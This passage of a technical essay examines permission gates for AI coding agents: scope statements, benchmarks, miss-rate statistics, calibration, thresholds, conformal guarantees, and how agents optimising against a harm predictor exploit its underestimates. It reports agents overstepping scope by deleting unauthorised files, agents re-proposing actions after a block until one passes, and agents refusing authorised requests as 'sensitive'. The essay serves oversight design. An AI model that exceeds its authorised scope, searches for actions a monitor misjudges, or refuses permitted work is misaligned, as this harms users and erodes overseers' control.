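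The original requests contained some clues about scope. The best of the ten settings in the common procedure missed 29% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of authorised ones, a sum of 0.59. Presumably that model inferred part of the scope from file names and ordinary working habits. Whether the scope can be inferred affects whether a test is fair. A careful colleague would hesitate before deleting another person's files even if nobody had forbidden it, but could hardly guess that a request for "my stale artifacts" covers auth and not billing.

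So most of these misses are poor evidence that the models cannot recognise a broken rule. They are still failures of the gate, which approved actions without establishing whether the user had permitted them. It could have asked the user, as Yang and colleagues recommend when the scope is unclear, but they did not measure how often this would interrupt the user. If the gate asked about every vague request, it would bring back the stream of prompts it was meant to replace.

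### Who can supply the rules

The result is partly circular because Yang and colleagues derived the scope statements from the reference answers, so the added text encodes the rules that define the labels. The gates still made errors in applying those rules. The experiment measures how gates perform when the rules are complete and correct. It did not test whether a user in a hurry would write such rules, or how gates perform when the rules are incomplete. Yang and colleagues cite *Intent Contracts* (2026), in which clarifying only the terms for the environment still left wrong targets in 40–49% of the runs that changed anything.

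In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) studied a situation closer to that of someone writing rules in advance. He tested models on 2,643 synthetic tool calls against general rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. With one-sentence definitions, the eight leading models detected 85–90% of hazards but interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions. Two language models then wrote examples and counterexamples for each rule without access to the test cases or labels. One of these sets raised detection by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points on all 23 models he compared and reduced false alarms on 21. For the model Jev 1.14, the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

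This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The writers had the same rulebook as the labellers, so the examples could convey distinctions that the short definitions omitted. Beno also works for Agent Approve, whose product uses a gate of this kind. His rules describe hazards that a company can define once for everyone, as it could with "Never delete another user's files." Somebody still has to supply the limits that apply to a particular task, such as "Only the auth component, this time."

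Stating the scope changes the agent's behaviour as well as the gate's. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for a statement of what the user consented to. With the gate disabled, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired runs without the statement and in none of those with it. In Yang and colleagues' reruns, scope statements eliminated out-of-scope proposals, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

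Qu and colleagues draw a different lesson from this effect, regarding a stated scope as a flaw in a benchmark because an agent can then match its actions to the text without inferring any boundary. Yang and colleagues treat the same text as a remedy. Both views are reasonable because they answer different questions. A developer whose users will write vague requests needs the miss rate measured without a scope statement, while one who can require a statement before the agent starts needs the rate measured with it. A miss rate published without specifying whether the scope was stated is nearly useless to either developer.

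### Benchmarks that change only the permission

A predictor can score well on an ordinary safety test by learning that refunds and deletions are suspicious. Several 2026 benchmarks prevent this by keeping the operation the same and changing only the evidence that it is permitted.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places each operation in two situations where it is allowed and two where it is forbidden. For example, a refund might be issued under an active delegation in one situation and after that delegation has been withdrawn in another. Three security experts labelled the cases. Two of the eight guardrail configurations classified all 160 test inputs correctly. Every input included the policy and the evidence, so this supports the view that capable models can apply a rule when they have it. Qwen3Guard, a classifier for harmful content, allowed 72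 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because an operation such as a refund contains nothing harmful to detect.

The benchmark also separates real denials from failed reviews. When the researchers asked the small model Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation, it returned no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 inputs, depending on the run. Each failure blocked the operation, so at most two of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but only 10 to 13 of the 80 lawful ones did. The apparent protection came largely from failed reviews, as did Claude Code's apparent improvement with a stronger model.

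On a separate set of 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, the larger Qwen3.5-27B incorrectly approved one request. Adding a second reviewer and requiring both to approve prevented that error, but it also blocked 171 lawful requests that the first reviewer had approved. A count of prevented harms would include the prevented error but leave out the 171 blocked requests.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without a separate predictor. Each of its 135 pairs repeats one request but changes either who wrote the instruction or what the user's session permits. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the authorised case and declines in the other. When the researchers withheld the information that distinguished the two cases, the inputs were identical. Ten models then passed 5.8% of pairs through random variation, compared with 49% when they had the information.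 Even with it, they failed to carry out 37% of authorised requests, most often explaining that the resource was sensitive. Blocking every unauthorised call would have raised the pass rate only to 63%, because blocking cannot make an agent carry out authorised requests.

Someone with time to specify only one detail of a task should specify the target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the clarity of the intended action, the clarity of its target and the reach of its effects across 2,208 prompts. Among runs where the agent acted, it changed a wrong object in 9.6% of cases when the prompt named a unique target and in 75.1% when the target was vaguest. Making the action vague had a weaker effect, raising the rate from 31.9% to 50.4%, and the reach of the effects made almost no difference. Agents also asked more questions as the target became less clear, perhaps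 because "which branch do you mean?" has an obvious answer.

Other benchmarks state permissions explicitly from the start. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gives each task a contract that specifies the assignment and its limits. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which tests 100 user tasks and 634 adversarial calls, counts a block as a request for the user's permission. When the scope is unclear, asking is better than refusing outright, provided someone is there to answer.

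### A scope statement for one task

The AmPermBench request for "my stale artifacts" with ticket numbers 48xx could carry this statement:

> Delete only artefacts in dev that alex owns, that belong to the auth component, that have ticket numbers starting with 48, and whose status is stale. For example, obj-dev-auth-4812-ckpt qualifies if the storage listing confirms its owner and status. obj-dev-billing-4812 does not qualify because it belongs to billing. Block the whole command if any target fails a condition, even if the deletion is small or reversible. If the listing does not show an artefact's owner or status, ask alex before deleting it.

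Yang and colleagues tested the conditions on environment, owner and component. The ticket range and the word "stale" come from the original request. The example and counterexample follow Beno's approach. The line about small or reversible deletions is there because Codex's reviewer approved actions despite low authorisation. The instruction to ask covers missing facts, since no wording of the rule can supply them.

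Applied to the files in the benchmark, the statement gives these results:

| File | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| obj-dev-auth-4812-ckpt | Allow once the listing confirms owner and status | Meets the other conditions |
| obj-dev-billing-4812 | Block | Belongs to billing |
| obj-dev-auth-active-log | Block | Has no ticket number starting with 48 |
| obj-dev-auth-4812-s | Depends on the listing | Its name fits the environment, component and ticket range |

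The reference answer counts the last file as protected, although its name differs from a permitted file's only in the ending. A predictor that receives the scope statement and the delete command, but not the storage listing, has no sound basis for allowing the deletion of one file and blocking the deletion of the other.

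## Measuring misses, checking calibration and setting the threshold

Even after a developer has settled which actions count as harmful, the miss rate is hard to measure. Real dangerous actions are rare, so the counts are small, and they leave out misses that nobody notices.

### How well a miss rate is known

Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's gate, based on about nine misses in 52 real actions. A 95% confidence interval, calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples, runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions and the predictor judges 90 of them, the other 10 go through unjudged, and the total that get through could plausibly be between 18 and 37.

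Repeating a test narrows the interval less than it seems to. In a test of planted instructions, Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against auto mode. When a test of n independent attempts finds no misses, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the m that solves:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

For n = 720, the limit is about 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If a scenario that fails once always fails, its ten runs amount to one observation, so n is 72 and the limit is about 4%. The effective number of attempts is usually between 72 and 720. It equals 720 / (1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0.5 gives 131 attempts and a limit of 2.3%. For someone worried about attacks outside the set, 72 is the safer number, because rerunning the same scenarios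 provides no information about new ones.

The same caution applies to the 6.6% miss rate of Claude Code's first stage. That is 3.4 of 52 actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of the model deciding differently from run to run, but the sample still has only 52 actions.

### A million actions

Even exact error rates are easy to misread when harm is rare. Suppose a gate checks a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate. It stops 83 dangerous actions and misses 17. It also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 acceptable ones. Its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is 83 / 4,083, or about 2%.

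A user of this gate would see 48 false alarms for every real one and might reasonably conclude that the gate was broken, even though it stops most dangerous actions. If one action in a hundred were dangerous, precision would be 68% with the same two error rates. Precision measured on a test set in which half the cases are harmful therefore does not apply where harmful cases are rarer.

Combining the two rates also assumes that both apply to the same traffic, but Anthropic measured them on different datasets. The assumption can fail badly, since Yang and colleagues found a 37% false-block rate for the same product on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

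### Silent misses and audits

Users complain about false blocks, but a miss goes unnoticed until someone discovers the damage. Someone had refused or flagged every action in Anthropic's 52 cases, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the actions that people overlook are also harder for the classifier to catch, the true miss rate is above 17%. People do overlook many dangerous actions; the paid testers in Anthropic's later study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

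A second Anthropic analysis has a similar gap because it leaves out harms that the company's safety pipeline did not flag. A model re-graded flagged sessions from May and June 2026 for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, as did 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

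A developer can look for silent misses by drawing allowed actions at random and having people label them. In the example above, the gate allows about 996,000 actions, 17 of them dangerous. A random audit of 10,000 allowed actions would find 0.17 misses on average, so it would usually find none. Finding none would still be consistent with about 300 misses per million actions, far more than the 100 dangerous actions in the example.

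Uneven sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. Suppose that 50,000 of the allowed actions delete data, send it elsewhere or change permissions, and that 15 of the 17 misses are among them. Auditing 5,000 of these finds 1.5 misses on average, nine times as many as before for half the work. To turn the findings into an estimate for all allowed actions, each miss counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

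estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / qᵢ, summed over the audited actions

Here y is 1 for a dangerous action and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability of drawing that action. A miss from the risky group, drawn with probability 0.1, counts as 10 misses. The other 946,000 actions also need a small chance of selection, because otherwise the developer is assuming that they are safe. If the developer audits 5,000 of them, each miss found there counts as about 190, so a single one can change the estimate substantially when so little is known about actions that look routine.

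### Errors in the labels

People rarely label thousands of actions by hand, so developers often use another model as the grader. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with the majority verdict of three people on 596 chatbot responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general language models, given a short rubric, rarely flagged harmless responses but found only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful ones. A developer who used the weakest of these to look for misses would have overlooked 94% of them. The three were small open models and Gao did not tune the rubric, so better graders surely exist.

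Gao suggests correcting a reported rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision. This works on data like his, where 45% of the responses were harmful, and goes wrong when harm is rare. His figures imply that the trained classifier flagged about 16% of harmless responses. On a set with 1% harmful responses it would flag about 17%, and multiplying by its precision of 0.835 would give 14%. A correction that survives a change in the base rate uses the grader's recall r (the share of harmful cases it finds) and its false-alarm rate a:

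true rate = (reported rate − a) / (r − a)

This gives the right answer, 1%, but only if a is known very accurately. In an audit of 10,000 allowed actions, the same grader would flag about 1,600, nearly all wrongly. The grader would still be useful as a filter, since people could review 1,600 actions instead of 10,000 and lose few of the real misses.

Human labels contain errors too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers blindly rechecked every response on which the automated grader and the first human label disagreed. Of the grader's 74 apparent misses, 16 were the human labeller's mistakes. Such review can only improve the grader's score, because nobody rechecks the cases where the grader and the human made the same mistake. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an annotator labelled 618 responses, most of them chosen because they were difficult for the grader. The annotator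 marked 494 as successful attacks, compared with the grader's 402. On responses where the grader's own five judgments had split, the annotator and the grader agreed no more often than chance. Human time is best spent reviewing these responses, which are easy to identify.

Some disagreements are about the labeling rules. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) examines replies that answer a harmful request with its protective opposite, such as explaining how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. Classing these replies as evasive instead of as refusals raised the measured non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points on the same text. In a small sample, a few such decisions can change the measured rate substantially. If a reviewer decided that the user had permitted three of the actions counted among Anthropic's nine misses, the miss rate would fall from 17% to 12% (6 in 49).

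Software faults can also corrupt labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a data pipeline that marked cases as compliant whenever a certain string was missing, even if the annotator's comment explained the violation. As a result, when an agent correctly flagged a contract for lacking mandatory tax clauses, the flag was counted as a false positive. Another case in the same test suite was labelled as if a full stop were a fatal violation, so no sound analysis could pass it. Any system that scored 100% on the suite must have been fitting the labels, and deliberately including an impossible case is a decent way to detect this.

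### What calibration error measures

Counting misses is enough to judge a gate at one threshold. Choosing the threshold based on how serious each type of error is also requires calibration, which means that of all actions the predictor gives a probability p of being harmful, a fraction p are harmful.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, sort N predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and calculate:

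ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions in a bin, and confidence is the average probability that the model gave its chosen label. For a gate it is more natural to compare predicted harm with observed harm, as in this invented example of 1,000 actions:

| Predicted harm | Actions | Average prediction | Observed harm | Contribution to ECE |
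|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| 0.2–0.5 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| 0.5–0.8 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.0125 |
| 0.8–1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.0125 |

The ECE is 0.056. The 0.35 estimate for deleting the March exports would fall in the second row, where one in five actions is harmful.

A low ECE does not make a predictor useful. A predictor that returned the overall base rate for every action would have an ECE of zero but could not tell any two actions apart. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests general language models as content moderators. Among the five ranked models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE but missed 54% of harmful items.

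The average also hides whether the errors fall on harmful or harmless items. Hu's Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence. OLMo had the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones. OLMo's pattern is more dangerous in a gate because the model confidently allows things it should stop.

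### How badly calibrated guard models are

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models, which are safety classifiers for chatbots, on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for classifying users' prompts and 11.4% for classifying responses. Most of the models whose confidence they plotted made the majority of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, which their accuracy did not justify.

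Calibration in prompt classification was worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The guard model WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% on adversarial prompts, compared with an average of 14.4% on the public prompt benchmarks. A developer who checked only its classifications would have missed this problem, because its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the adversarial prompts was 92.8%.

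Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. The subsets are small and the guards are old, so the exact figures don't matter much. But a gate judges the actions of agents, and checking its calibration on one agent's actions may similarly reveal little about its calibration on another's.

Newer guards are better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%. The paper also reports the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, did noticeably worse than LLaDA-Guard on this measure. A gate that escalates only doubtful actions to a person cannot catch these errors, because they were made with high confidence.

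### Repairing the probabilities

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. A classifier computes a raw score z, the log-odds of harm, before converting it to a probability. Temperature scaling divides that score by a constant T:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. The developer chooses T to fit labelled examples that the model was not trained on. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. For example, the average ECE for responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4% for Llama-Guard but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. Hu fitted T on half of his pooled data, tested on the other half, and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The contrast suggests that the method depends heavily on having labelled examples from the same source as the cases it is applied to.

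Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, treats the resulting probabilities as the guard's bias, and divides each label's probability on real inputs by its probability on the empty one. This helped most of the guards a little on prompts, but it raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. When a guard is right to call an empty input safe, that answer is a poor measure of its bias. WildGuard had called the empty input safe with 99.5% probability, so the correction multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by about 200. Its ECE fell almost to zero on two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, but rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, which mixes harmful and safe prompts.

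Temperature scaling cannot change the order in which a predictor ranks actions. It therefore leaves decisions unchanged at a threshold of 0.5, as Hu notes, and does not help choose which cases people should review. When Hu sent the least confident half of the items to review, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo. Scaling can change decisions at any other threshold. With T = 3, a raw estimate of one in a million becomes about 1%, so a gate with a low threshold could block an action it would otherwise have allowed.

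Training can improve the ranking as well as the probabilities. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) found that guards gave different scores to sentences with the same meaning. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 (safe) and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41 (unsafe). After Pinneri and Louizos trained six guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score, ECE fell by up to 40%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose for five of the six.

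Training towards the average of the paraphrases' scores made the guards more consistent partly by making them call everything safe, and accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a target that usually leaned towards the less safe scores. Greater consistency still did not always make a guard much more accurate. After training, the larger ShieldGemma changed its verdict about half as often, but its accuracy rose only from 48% to 49%. The gains were also uneven on unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk, where Llama Guard and Granite Guardian changed more of their confident "safe" verdicts after training than before.

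*ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of a response before it exists, using the chatbot's own probabilities for what it might write next. It was better calibrated than existing guards on nearly all the datasets tested. It is less clear what this approach would add for an agent's commands, which are short and reach the gate complete.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the calibrated probability that an action is harmful, C_harm the cost of allowing a harmful action and C_block the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × C_harm. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_harm is greater than (1 − p) × C_block, which rearranges to:

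block when p > C_block / (C_harm + C_block)

A threshold of 0.5 treats a false block and a missed harm as equally bad. In the March exports example, a threshold of 0.2 implies that deleting another team's files is only four times as bad as a false block, which few teams would accept. If a false block counts as 1 and the harm as 100,000, the threshold is about 0.00001, or one in 100,000. C_harm should be the damage that remains after other safeguards have acted. If backups restore the files in four cases out of five, C_harm falls to 20,000 and the threshold rises to 0.00005.

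ECE is barely sensitive to errors in such small probabilities. Suppose a predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability of harm to each action in a large group, but one in 10,000 of them is harmful. The gate allows them all, although their true risk is ten times the threshold of one in 100,000. This error adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the ECE, which is around 9% even for the best guards. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a group's risk is below the threshold, a developer would have to label about 300,000 of its actions and find none harmful.

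Some predictors cannot express a probability as small as one in 100,000. Hu had models rate their confidence in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and these ratings were better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities, but the scale is too coarse for a probability that small. Claude Code's first stage outputs only yes or no.

For these predictors, a developer can change the instructions, measure both error rates at each setting and compare total costs. Claude Code's gate provides two such settings: the first stage alone (6.6% misses, 8.5% false blocks) and both stages together (17% and 0.4%). Over a million actions with 100 dangerous ones, and a false block costing 1, the totals are:

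| Gate | Misses | False blocks | Cost if a harm costs 1,000 | Cost if a harm costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Both stages | 17 | 4,000 | 21,000 | 1,704,000 |
| First stage alone | 6.6 | 85,000 | 91,600 | 745,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

When a harm is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, the two-stage gate is clearly the best of the four options. At 100,000, it is worse than blocking everything, and the first stage alone is best. The first stage alone starts to beat the two-stage gate at about 7,800. That figure is rough, because the miss rates and false-block rates come from different datasets and the gap between the 6.6% and 17% miss rates amounts to about five actions. It also assumes that each additional false block is equally bad. At the first stage's false-block rate of 8.5%, a session would reach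 Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 judged actions, and many users would switch the gate off well before that.

Blocking everything does so well in the last column because the base rate, one in 10,000, is ten times the threshold, so a predictor with no information about an action should block it. It should allow an action only if there is evidence that lowers the risk to a tenth of the average. Such evidence exists for many ordinary actions, such as a read-only search, but seldom for a bulk deletion. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of action, with a much lower one for irreversible changes.

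A developer should also adjust a score calibrated on a test set for the base rate of harm in real traffic. Half of Hu's items were harmful, and on such a set a calibrated score of 0.35 corresponds to odds of 0.54 to 1. In traffic where one action in 10,000 is dangerous, those odds shrink by a factor of about 10,000, and the probability of harm is about 0.005%. The threshold of 0.001% then corresponds to a score of about 0.09 on the balanced set, and a test of ordinary size can check calibration at that score. The conversion holds only if dangerous and acceptable actions each look the same in use as they did in the test.

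Hu's own comparison, which weighs misses against false alarms, shows the same dependence. It favours OLMo when harmful content makes up 5% or less of the total, because OLMo raises few false alarms. But if one item in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, OLMo's error rates give it the highest total loss of the six general models, several times that of flagging everything. Rarity alone therefore does not justify a permissive predictor, because the choice depends on how often harm occurs multiplied by how bad a miss is.

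### Conformal risk control

There is a way to set a threshold that works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the threshold directly from labelled examples and prove a limit on the average error. To limit the miss rate to α, a developer collects n dangerous actions that played no part in training and has the predictor score each one. Let k(t) be how many of them the gate would allow at threshold t. The developer picks the highest threshold for which:

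(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next dangerous action as a miss, because its score is not yet known. If the score were known, the developer could choose the threshold using all n + 1 actions, keeping their average miss rate at or below α. The new action's chance of being missed would then be at most α, provided it is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1. The real threshold is at least as strict as this hypothetical one, so the same limit holds.

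With Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions, the rule would permit the following:

| Target miss rate | Misses permitted among the 52 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 5% | 1 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 1% | None suffices |

Even a threshold that catches all 52 gives (0 + 1) / 53, or 1.9%, so a developer can't certify a lower miss rate from 52 examples, however good the predictor is. A developer who asks for 1% gets the most conservative setting, which blocks everything.

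The limit also applies only to the average miss rate, taken over the possible sets of calibration examples as well as over the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. In one test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of 10% and got an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. But a developer has only one calibration set. With 52 examples and a target of 10%, about one set in twenty would lead to a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds 17%.

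Guaranteeing a maximum miss rate for the particular threshold in use takes more data. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, calculate that it takes about 300 dangerous cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 0.05. By the same calculation, 52 cases without a miss show only that the rate is at most 5.6%. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting 300 real cases means finding every dangerous action among about three million.

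### Which error the guarantee limits

The method gives a much weaker guarantee when developers apply it to all actions instead of only the dangerous ones. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it this way in a gate for agents that operate a phone. A trained harm predictor scores each tap or keystroke, and actions that score above the threshold go to a second model, which recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping. The method limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed.

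If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a gate that allows everything already meets a limit of 1%. Feng and colleagues say the setting ensures that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, which is slightly too strong. The limit is a percentage of all proposed actions, so if the gate executes only half of them, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful without exceeding the limit.

Rahman and colleagues found the same dilution inside single actions. A command to send money has several fields, and an attacker mainly needs to change the recipient. On the benchmark InjecAgent, a gate with a limit of 10% across all fields let through 2.9% overall but allowed every one of the attacked recipients and similar targets. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of field kept violations in target fields within a 1% limit for all six models. However, rejecting flagged calls under a 2% limit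 cut task success to about 10%, from 35% with no defence. Restoring the flagged fields to trusted values brought it back to 25%. Credentials were too rare for a threshold of their own, since the six models together supplied about 91 examples, enough for a limit of about 3%.

### When the agent changes

All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Fifty-two actions from 52 unrelated sessions might come close to meeting this assumption. But if an agent made the same mistake five times in one session, those five actions count as closer to one example than five, so the effective n is smaller than the number of actions.

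*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) warns that updating the agent breaks the assumption. A new agent may stop making the old mistakes and start making different mistakes that the predictor scores differently. The old examples may then no longer represent what the agent does, and somebody has to collect new examples. Updating the predictor is less of a problem, because the developer can rescore the old examples in minutes.

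The shift can also come from a change in the predictor's input. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes models calibrated while answering alone and then deployed where they read other agents' answers. The questions are the same, but the models score the options differently, so the guarantee fails. By the same reasoning, a developer who starts showing a critic model the agent's explanations has to recalibrate it.

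Rahman and colleagues measured the effect of such a shift. They set a single threshold on attacks whose exact text reappeared in the agent's command, then kept it fixed when they removed that text. Under a 2% limit, violations averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the average within the limit, to 0.04%, but when the detector could barely recognise those attacks, the gate altered or blocked 84% of harmless fields.

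Feng and colleagues reduce the need for new labels by reweighting the existing calibration examples. If banking apps make up 5% of those examples and 20% of actual use, each banking example counts four times. Reweighting corrects for a changed mix of familiar situations, but it can't supply examples of a mistake that no earlier agent made.

Another method, conformal decision theory, drops the assumption. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it to control an agent's average loss over the long run, whatever the order in which cases arrive. The method adjusts how cautious the gate is as losses occur, so those losses have to be detected. An undetected miss would count as a success and make the gate more permissive. Controlling the long-run average also doesn't rule out a severe early loss, such as the loss of a production database.

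The gate can upset the predictor's calibration. When it blocks an action, the agent proposes another, and the action that finally runs is the first that the predictor scores as safe. Calibration on first proposals does not cover these later ones. Training the agent against the gate can upset calibration further, because, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes, optimising a policy makes the new data depend on the old.

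## What happens when an agent optimises against predicted harm

A predictor can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the actions an agent carries out, because the agent's choices depend on the predictions. Suppose an agent has 100 ways to do a task, each with a true expected cost of 1.0. The predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its predictions average about 1.0 across the 100 actions. The lowest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages −2.51. If the agent chooses the action with the lowest prediction, that prediction therefore averages:

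1.0 − 0.3 × 2.51 ≈ 0.25

The chosen action still causes harm of 1.0. Its predicted harm is a quarter of that because the agent picked the action whose harm the predictor underestimated most.

A threshold does not prevent this. With a threshold of 0.4, each of the 100 actions has a 2.3% chance of passing. If a cost of 1.0 counts as dangerous, a developer who tested the gate on single actions would measure a miss rate of 2.3%, but an agent that could try all 100 would get at least one dangerous action through 90% of the time.

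More search makes the gap wider. The lowest prediction averages 0.54 with 10 actions and 0.03 with 1,000. The gap narrows when the actions differ in true cost, because a low prediction is then partly deserved. If the true costs are also normally distributed, the share of the apparent improvement that is real is:

σ²(true costs) / [σ²(true costs) + σ²(errors)]

If the true costs have a standard deviation of 0.1, 10% of the predicted improvement is real. Of 100 actions, the one with the lowest predicted cost then has an average prediction of 0.21 and an average true cost of 0.92. If the true costs vary as much as the errors do, half of the predicted improvement is real. Choosing the action with the lowest predicted harm usually reduces harm, but by less than predicted.

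Most agents take whichever action best serves the task among those the gate allows, not the one with the lowest predicted harm. That can be worse, because dangerous shortcuts are often the most rewarding actions. If the predictor underestimates a shortcut's harm and the gate allows it, the agent can choose it over a safe action that the predictor judged correctly.

### How a cost critic comes to underestimate

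Researchers have studied this effect most closely in reinforcement learning. A cost critic's estimate for action a in state s is:

Q_C(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c₀ is the safety cost of the current step, c₁ that of the next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count for less. Training looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R and J_C are the policy's expected total reward and cost, and d is the permitted cost. A common method turns the limit into a price per unit of cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ. The policy maximises the expected value of Q_R(s, a) − λ(Q_C(s, a) − d), where Q_R is the equivalent estimate for reward. Training then adjusts the price, in steps whose size depends on η:

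λ ← max(0, λ + η × (estimated cost − d))

Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's true cost is 28 and the critic's estimate is 24. With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, training lowers the penalty weight λ to 0.4 even though the policy is over the limit. An accurate estimate would have raised it to 0.8. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. But training compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so a small error near the limit can reverse the adjustment to λ.

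The errors also tend to fall on the unsafe side. A critic seldom waits for the end of an episode to learn what an action cost. It uses its own estimate for the next state as part of the target, which is called bootstrapping. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give the update for an agent that is trying to reduce its cost:

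Q_C(s, a) ← Q_C(s, a) + α[c + γ min Q_C(s′, a′) − Q_C(s, a)]

The step size is α, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. This is the choice among 100 actions again. If each estimate contains an error ε that averages zero, then:

E[min(Q_C(s′, a′) + ε)] ≤ min Q_C(s′, a′)

The underestimate enters the target for the previous state, then the target for the state before that. Suppose the selection lowers the estimate by 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99. The accumulated error approaches 0.1 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or 9.9, so the critic would learn a true future harm of 20 as about 10. In practice the error is often smaller, because an agent that keeps taking an underestimated action also keeps causing the harm, and the critic learns from that. But the critic is corrected only after the harm has happened, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be when the agent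 has access to a company's storage.

Many agents adjust the policy gradually towards actions with lower estimated cost instead of computing an exact minimum. Gao and colleagues argue that this also leads to underestimation if the steps are small and the critic is noisy. The pressure towards underestimation exists only while λ is above zero, since cost doesn't otherwise affect the policy. It is therefore strongest when an accurate estimate matters most.

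### Evidence that underestimated cost leads to violations

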